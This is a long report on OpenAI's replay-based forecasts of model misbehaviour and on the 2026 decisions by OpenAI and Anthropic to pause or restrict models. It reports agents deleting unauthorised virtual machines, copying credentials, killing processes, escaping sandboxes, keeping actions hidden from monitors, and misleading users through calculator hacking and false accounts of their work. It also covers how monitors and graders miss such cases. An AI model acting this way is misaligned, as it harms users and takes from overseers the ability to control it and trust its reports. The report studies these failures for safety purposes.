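A perfect forecast has an error of 1. For harassment, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 63.4. The error was therefore 63.4 ÷ 36.5, or about 1.7. A forecast of 110 would have had the same error, but an underestimate is usually worse for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

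These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

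The median error across the models studied was 1.5. According to OpenAI's post, the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger, which only loosely fits the error of 21 for calculator hacking.

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content consists of real prompts that have previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on 13 cases in which the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and the usual test did so in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with little change, the results were closer, with 20 correct predictions for the simulation and 16 for the usual test.

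The difficult prompts can mislead because they are an unusual sample. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted the fall. Its one wrong prediction among the 13 was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common although both methods had predicted a decrease.

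It is harder to beat the assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but a statistical test gave no evidence that it was more accurate overall. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI reasonably stresses the large changes because they matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. A developer that sees a forecast of a large increase has to decide whether the model has got worse or the simulation is wrong.

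### Whether these were real predictions

OpenAI's post describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their predictions and scoring rules in advance. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 had been public for weeks. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide on the release.

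After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. In the other, which had favoured the simulation, the team had copied the earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With both corrected, the simulation did better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8. The difference was still only just statistically significant, but Williams and colleagues say it no longer counts as a confirmed prediction. The original forecasts from before the release did better in 7 of 9 categories, but the difference was not statistically significant.

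The comparison also puts the difficult prompts at a slight disadvantage, because OpenAI did not design them to estimate rates. To get a rate from them, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of just three earlier models.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. People had made these requests to GPT-5.4 itself, so any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulation.

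Most of the largest errors came from imitating the product imperfectly. With a perfect imitation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating the answers with different software from the live service, which it says it has since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

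In the median category, the actual rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. A forecast based on several months of conversations can therefore be out of date when it is made, and Williams and colleagues now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

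### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. It does little harm in itself, but it misleads the user about where an answer came from.

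This behaviour was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT during the period studied. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. The simulation started from old conversations that did not contain the behaviour, because GPT-5 did not do it. A replay can thus reveal a failure that is missing from the records it uses.

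One success in hindsight is limited evidence, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because the behaviour was fairly common and the audit had only this one new failure to find. The method would have detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but it badly underestimated how often the behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0, and the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's. The audit can succeed as long as a new behaviour turns up at all, even if the forecast of its rate is wrong.

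### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

If models behave better when they suspect a test, a replay is useful only if it does not look like one to the model. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional evaluations, the figure ranged from 98.9 to 100 percent.

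The traditional tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for reasoning about who was overseeing it or how they would judge its answer. This appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.076 percent of simulated ones, but in 62 to 76 percent of the alignment tests. The tests may prompt more reasoning about oversight simply because they tempt GPT-5.2 to deceive someone. But explicit statements that it was in an alignment test were also far more common in those tests than in real or simulated use.

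This was the easiest case for a replay because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier answers in the conversations it was continuing. A new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and might notice that the earlier answers are not in its own style. It would not necessarily suspect a test, because real users also switch models mid-conversation.

### Replaying employees' work with agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the files, servers and websites it used have often changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also be risky, because it could leak data or delete files during the test.

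OpenAI's solution is to have another model imitate the tools by making up a plausible result whenever the agent runs a command. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each.

To measure realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and the simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. If the judge cannot tell them apart, it picks the simulated one half of the time. At first it did so only 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the simulator more material to work from:

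- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands;
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

With all of these, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5 percent of the time.

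That is close to chance, but only for this judge. The team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and a stronger model might spot differences that GPT-5.4 misses. Realism also matters only because it should make the forecast accurate. The team checked accuracy more directly by having GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions, and misaligned behaviour occurred at roughly the same rates as in the real sessions.

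OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and describes nearly all of the misbehaviour as minor. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

OpenAI graded each case on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Both models reached level 3 at a rate of 0.01 percent, and neither reached level 4. If the comparison used all 120,000 trajectories, 0.01 percent is about 12 cases per model, which is too few to show whether serious cases were, say, a third more frequent with GPT-5.5.

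The result also depends on what the grader can detect. On 21 real internal sessions that people had rated as level 3, the grader agreed 97.6 percent of the time. To test how it would handle a kind of misconduct its instructions didn't cover, OpenAI deleted the description of each category in turn. The grader still rated 95 percent of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. Since staff mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, they could have overlooked a serious failure of a new kind even if the replay had produced it. OpenAI was working on extra checks for unusual cases at lower levels.

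### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports a more worrying forecast from replays of internal coding work, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of staff already using the new model showed increases of similar size. This is the best published evidence that replays can predict how agents will behave inside a company, although the replays and the monitoring both relied on an AI grader and could miss the same actions.

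The monitoring also gives an idea of what level 3 can look like. In one case, a user had allowed the model to delete three particular virtual machines. When it could not find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. In another case, a job could not read its files in cloud storage, so the model searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine.

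OpenAI suspects that greater persistence was part of the cause, especially at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. Instructions urging the model to keep going could strengthen the effect. OpenAI judged the overall rates low and released the model.

The attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, began two days after the date on the system card. A replay of ordinary coding could not have predicted the attack, but this replay had correctly shown a growing tendency to get around restrictions to finish a task.

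For ChatGPT, the simulation predicted about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5 and found no calculator hacking. It flagged a few changes as statistically significant, including a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers. But the statistical test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour in ChatGPT because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promised to prioritise such checks, which are the method's main advantage. A developer that keeps improving its simulation has to keep the old version running long enough to check that version's forecasts.

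### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write a new final answer to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with the actual rates in ChatGPT.

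Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use. These are good results for conversations that are two to three years old, many of them very short, with about 3 percent containing only a greeting.

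An outside auditor usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat did much worse on the six categories most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour, since an error cannot be less than 1. They probably averaged the two figures differently. It is still plausible that WildChat did worse on these categories, because people chatting in 2023 rarely gave a model tools and a long job to do.

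In a further test, GPT-5.4 Thinking judged the answers of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that behaviour in everyday chat may provide some information about serious risks, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults. If the second explanation is right, a good score on either test would provide little evidence about rare, serious failures.

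OpenAI ran all of these comparisons itself. No other developer appears to have published forecasts and then checked them against its own traffic, so it is unclear how well the method works for other companies' models.

### Limits for long tasks

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one case. The finding that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misalignment covers only more common behaviour. Williams and colleagues wanted at least ten cases before they counted a new kind, and in a sample of about 700,000 they could be confident of finding that many only if the behaviour occurred at least once in 35,000 answers. They also had to assume that the audit would detect anything that appeared ten times.

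Replay sets for agents are even smaller. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions would have about a 30 percent chance of not appearing in 120,000 replays.

Williams and colleagues propose replaying risky sessions more often and giving each one less weight in the results. For example, if the sample contained ten times the usual share of sessions with a missing password, each misaligned action found in them would count as a tenth of an action. This would make rare failures easier to find, provided that the developer knows which situations are risky.

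The method also simulates only one response. For an agent, that can include many tool calls, since its turn lasts until it reports back to the user. But a job that runs for days may involve many such turns, with corrections from the user in between. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Those results may not carry over to long tasks, where a small overstep in one turn can lead to a larger one in the next. A replay also stops before the user reacts, so it leaves out the kind of evidence that Sheahan (2026) uses in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* to find failures nobody had thought to look for.

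Another weakness is that the graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the chain of thought. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop may come from the grader missing more cases. OpenAI could check this by testing the grader on known cases from each model.

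The records are a particular problem when the new model is more persistent than the old one. The new model can react to an obstacle in its own way, but once it goes further than the old model did, the simulator has to guess what its commands would return. OpenAI's long-running model searched its sandbox for an hour before it found a flaw. A simulator would have had to invent that hour of results and decide whether there was a flaw to find. The grader could still have caught the attempt, which is enough to show what the model tends to do. But if the simulator had made every attempt look hopeless, the model might have given up sooner than it really did.

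Staff also give a more capable model harder and longer jobs, which the old records do not contain. OpenAI partly got around this for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by also replaying sessions in which employees used an unfinished version of the new model. These sessions are closer to the work the finished model will be given, but OpenAI can collect them only by letting staff use the model before the replay has shown how it behaves.

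## How developers decide to pause, restrict and resume

When a replay or a monitor flags a possible problem with a model, people at the company have to decide whether to pause it, how far to restrict it, and what would justify resuming its use. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026 and published parts of their reasoning.

### The decisions of 2026

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Evidence for restarting |
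|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model (told on 20 July) | Misconduct in limited internal use | Staff access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Replay of earlier failures with new safeguards |
| OpenAI, Astra (7 August) | "Critical" cyber ability not ruled out | Internal work below a new security standard | Not disclosed | Different for each project | Move to an environment that meets the standard |
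| OpenAI, reinforcement learning (told on 18 August) | Hugging Face attack; Astra's cyber ability | Training of the latest models meant for release | Not disclosed | Two weeks | Hardened research systems, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest training run (told on 18 August) | The same | One planned run | Not disclosed | Until 28 August; start not disclosed | Smaller runs; new requirements in place |
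| OpenAI, September halt | Agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Not disclosed | 11 days, to 1 October | Break-out attempts by OpenAI's own agents, then repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Failed alignment tests | Public release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, tests and training (told on 31 August) | Incidents in its own tests | External cyber evaluations, higher-risk training environments | Unclear | Several weeks | Unclear |
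| Anthropic, one model (told on 30 November) | Testing not finished | Part of its internal use | Unclear | While testing continued | Unclear |
| Anthropic, next model (told on 30 November) | Higher standard, no incident | Start of pre-training | Unclear; the chief executive announced it | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own view of its progress |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait (told on 30 November) | Any new model that advances the frontier | Its use in research on more capable models | Unclear; the chief executive announced it | 14 days | End of the period |

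OpenAI's posts from July to the start of September give no person or committee as the decision-maker. They say "we" throughout.

Nearly all of these stops were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was paused, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during its delay. The September halt was the broadest, covering training, evaluation and tool use for all of OpenAI's most capable models.

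### What the frameworks require

OpenAI has a written procedure for such decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group works from a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and how well they work. The group judges the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership. Under the framework, leadership can approve or reject this advice, so the group cannot stop a model itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result.

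The framework is based on what a model can do, and its rule on development applies only at the "Critical" level. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, had the lower rating of "High" for cybersecurity. The rule therefore gave OpenAI no reason to stop training it, however it behaved.

OpenAI has also committed more broadly to slow or stop work on systems that it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This commitment covers misconduct by models at any level of ability, but it applies only if continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and OpenAI decides what is unacceptable. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework matches the events of 2026 more closely, because it lists loss of control as a risk and gives a model evading its developer's controls as an example. Several of OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, but the company's posts on the summer pauses cite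 either the Preparedness Framework or no framework.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises it as a set of safeguards that Anthropic must add as models reach certain levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer binds itself to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, so its later pauses were voluntary.

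### Pauses after an incident

OpenAI paused the long-running model because of things the model had already done. The post about it mentions no threshold and no advisory group, so the people responsible for the trial probably used their own judgement.

OpenAI had a more definite basis for its decision to restart. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

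This was an easy test for the safeguards because OpenAI had designed them with those same failures in mind. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replayed run does not always repeat the original misconduct, so some runs may have gone well by luck. The result also depends on what counts as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands were hanging and it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The instruction timed out before it took effect, so "low severity" fairly describes the outcome but less clearly describes the attempt. Still, a test this limited can support the decision OpenAI was making, which was only whether to let a few employees use the model again under monitoring.

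According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face attack by immediately halting frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed its computing jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

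OpenAI says it slowed down because of the attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It doesn't give the dates of the two weeks, so an outsider cannot tell whether they began before 7 August, when the Astra finding became public. In an interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also cited "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. The attack was probably the main cause, since OpenAI elsewhere presents the pause as its response to it. The framework did not dictate the pause, and OpenAI wrote in the same post that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

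OpenAI held back the largest planned run for longer because it first wanted to use smaller runs to see how the model behaved, check whether the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Neither post gives the results of the smaller runs or states what results would have been good enough. OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs at that point, so it did not decide the order by size alone.

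The August changes also set a procedure for pausing individual runs. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In June the on-call team had let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert. Under the new rule, teams should stop a run when they are in doubt, which will cause some unnecessary pauses. If, to use invented numbers, 1 alert in 100 is real and the teams can clear 90 percent of the false ones in time, they would make about ten unnecessary pauses for every necessary one. That may be acceptable for a single run, although a team under pressure to deliver results could come to judge too many alerts "conclusively" false.

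### The September halt

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped most work with its most capable models and promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). This promise set no standard in advance for judging whether the safeguards were sufficient. On 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed, the company published its reasons for restarting.

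According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had set teams of agents to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using unknown flaws they found in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. After the July attack, OpenAI had cut most of its research systems' outside connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes AI training, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as finding weaknesses in "almost every one of these services".

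OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and restarted training on 1 October without access to the live internet. Models that need to practise browsing now use stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

The evidence is better than it was for the long-running model, because the agents searched for new weaknesses instead of repeating old failures. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 also used non-trivial routes, so the case for restarting depends as much on the monitors as on the barriers to internet access.

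The monitors also gave some reason for concern. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

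Anthropic also stopped work after incidents, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted that the company had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious, and that they happened partly because it had not filtered out all of its broken training environments. It makes sense to pause training as well as tests, because a model trained on tasks it cannot properly complete may learn to look for improper ways to complete them.

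### A capability threshold

For Astra, OpenAI acted on what the model might be able to do. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, with no human help;
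- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a high-level goal alone.

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet a stricter security standard. The framework most clearly drove this decision, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI applied the framework cautiously, pausing the work before it had established that Astra had crossed the framework's threshold.

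In a post on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. The release decision came 25 days after OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra met the threshold. This was possible because a Critical rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards but does not forbid the model.

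A capability threshold lets a company act before anything goes wrong, on terms it wrote when no product was waiting for release. But a model's capability is a poor guide to how it behaves. In OpenAI's tests on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. If OpenAI had used only capability ratings to decide which model to restrict, it would have chosen Astra, even though Astra behaved better. That could still be the right choice, because a rare failure by Astra could do much more damage, but a company that considers only capability cannot weigh the potential damage against the likelihood of misbehaviour.

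### GPT-6.1 Astra and the failed alignment tests

OpenAI held back Astra's planned successor because of how the model behaved. It had aimed to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Boston 25 News (2026), drawing on *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was too willing to mislead users about its actions and to go beyond what they had asked without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it had regressed in both respects. The *Journal* wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, but the Associated Press wrote that OpenAI was delaying it.

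Jain said a model should stay within the scope of its task, but should also avoid "laziness" and keep going when it runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, and its unauthorised behaviour had to be weighed against that gain.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, an agent runs into an obstacle in each one. In 900 there is a permitted way round, such as installing a missing package, and in the other 100 the only way round breaks a rule. An agent that gives up at every obstacle breaks no rules but finishes nothing, while one that always pushes on finishes the 900 and breaks a rule in the other 100. Training that only makes an agent more or less persistent moves it between these two results.

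An agent that could tell the two kinds of obstacle apart would finish the 900 and stop at the 100. So the trade-off exists at least partly because agents don't reliably distinguish them. Anthropic's Siren test also suggests this, since stating the sandbox's rules removed most of the overstepping. Astra is some evidence that a developer can improve capability and compliance together, because OpenAI found it more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to comply with restrictions. Its successor lost some of that improvement, which is a good reason to repeat conduct tests for every new version, even a minor one.

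This is the only published decision in which a company held back a finished model mainly because of how it behaved in tests. No report links the decision to a Preparedness Framework threshold. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not published a number for that bar. The decision seems to have been a judgement about test results, but not an arbitrary one.

Jain described an "extremely high bar" for what OpenAI ships to users, and said the company wants development to be safe internally too. The *Journal* noted that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to ship. If staff may use a model that is not good enough for customers, OpenAI applies its strictest test to public release, even though the worst failures happened in internal use. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

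### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Amodei's first essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out on 12 September. He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but the only step Anthropic took on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Infobae observed that any slowdown depended on agreements with other companies and governments.

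Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns patterns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights and strengthen alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

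The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and, separately, limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. The limit on internal use is the measure most relevant to the gap between tests and internal use, because it restricts staff access before anything has gone wrong. It is also the least documented measure, and IANS reports it in a single sentence.

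After training any new model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

Two weeks is a long time compared with the 24 hours of testing that Claude Mythos Preview got before staff could use it in agentic tools. The exempt work would also give Anthropic real sessions to monitor. How much they would reveal depends on their number. Suppose that staff run 5,000 exempt sessions a day and that monitors catch every failure:

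| Length of wait | Sessions | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 70,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 60 days | 300,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 90 days | 450,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

On these invented figures, two weeks is long enough to catch moderately rare failures, and waiting longer helps mainly with very rare ones. Real monitors miss some failures, so the true chances of catching them would be lower.

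Stix and colleagues most feared that a scheming model would take part in safety research, and the exemption in the 14-day rule allows a new model to do that research. Anthropic has to use its best models on safety at some point if safety research is to keep up, but it could give a new model less access during those 14 days.

None of this followed automatically from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contained a pledge to pause. Amodei does promise that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to notice when it has reached that point and then stop. The objection is a good one, because a promise to stop is worth little without some description of the evidence that would trigger a stop.

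### Whether outsiders can recognise a safety pause

AI projects run late for many reasons, including technical problems and shortages of computing power or money. A company that calls such a delay a safety pause gets credit for something it would have done anyway. In the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one commenter responded to the August announcement by raising OpenAI's finances, and another pointed out that the company had paused only some of its training, for two weeks. The technology site tbreak misread the timing, reporting that OpenAI "is pausing" its training, whereas OpenAI's post describes the two weeks in the past tense.

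Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, criticises Anthropic because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts, and because Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company kept releasing products as usual, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, though the blogger concedes that a change in stock indexes that day may explain some of the rise.

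The same objection applies to the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and the line between them is often blurred. According to Tech Trenches, the essay does not mention anyone who will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the Tech Trenches blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Anthropic is also unlikely to have relabelled a missed deadline afterwards, because it described the delay before November began. The prospectus cannot show that security was the only reason for the delay, or that the work would otherwise have been ready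 on time.

Amodei's reply is that outsiders should be able to look inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued in the September essay that evaluators inside a company can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so it was probably there when the company decided on the delay. An evaluator there could compare the old schedule with the new one and ask staff why it had changed. That would answer the objection quite well, if someone gave the evaluator the task and the documents.

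OpenAI's September halt left more evidence outside the company. During the break-out tests, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw. This confirms that OpenAI did serious security work around that time, but the only evidence that training stopped for 11 days is OpenAI's own statement.

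Outsiders can also consider what a developer gave up by pausing. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A pause is more credible if the company loses part of its lead, but that loss is hard to judge from outside too, because the company can use the time to improve existing products. The most believable case is GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned release and said publicly that its new model was more deceptive than the last one, a reason a company would be unlikely to invent.

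### The November proposals

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. Two proposals from November 2026, neither of which is in force, were meant to address this by making all companies slow down together.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a proposal on 22 November. Exame (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on a common limit on their models' capability and to stay below it until they can monitor the models' behaviour better. They would have to agree on how to measure capability and what a company must demonstrate before it may exceed the limit. He gives the example of a working alternative to monitors that read the chain of thought.

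One of the measures he suggests is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gave the actual tokens of a text with N tokens the probabilities p_1 to p_N, then

loss = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_N) / N

and perplexity = e^loss, if the logarithms are natural ones. Lower values mean better prediction. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, this means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent and GPT-4 one of 40 percent. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the figure would be about 50 percent, but he does not know which ones. He offers this range as an extrapolation and not as the proposed limit.

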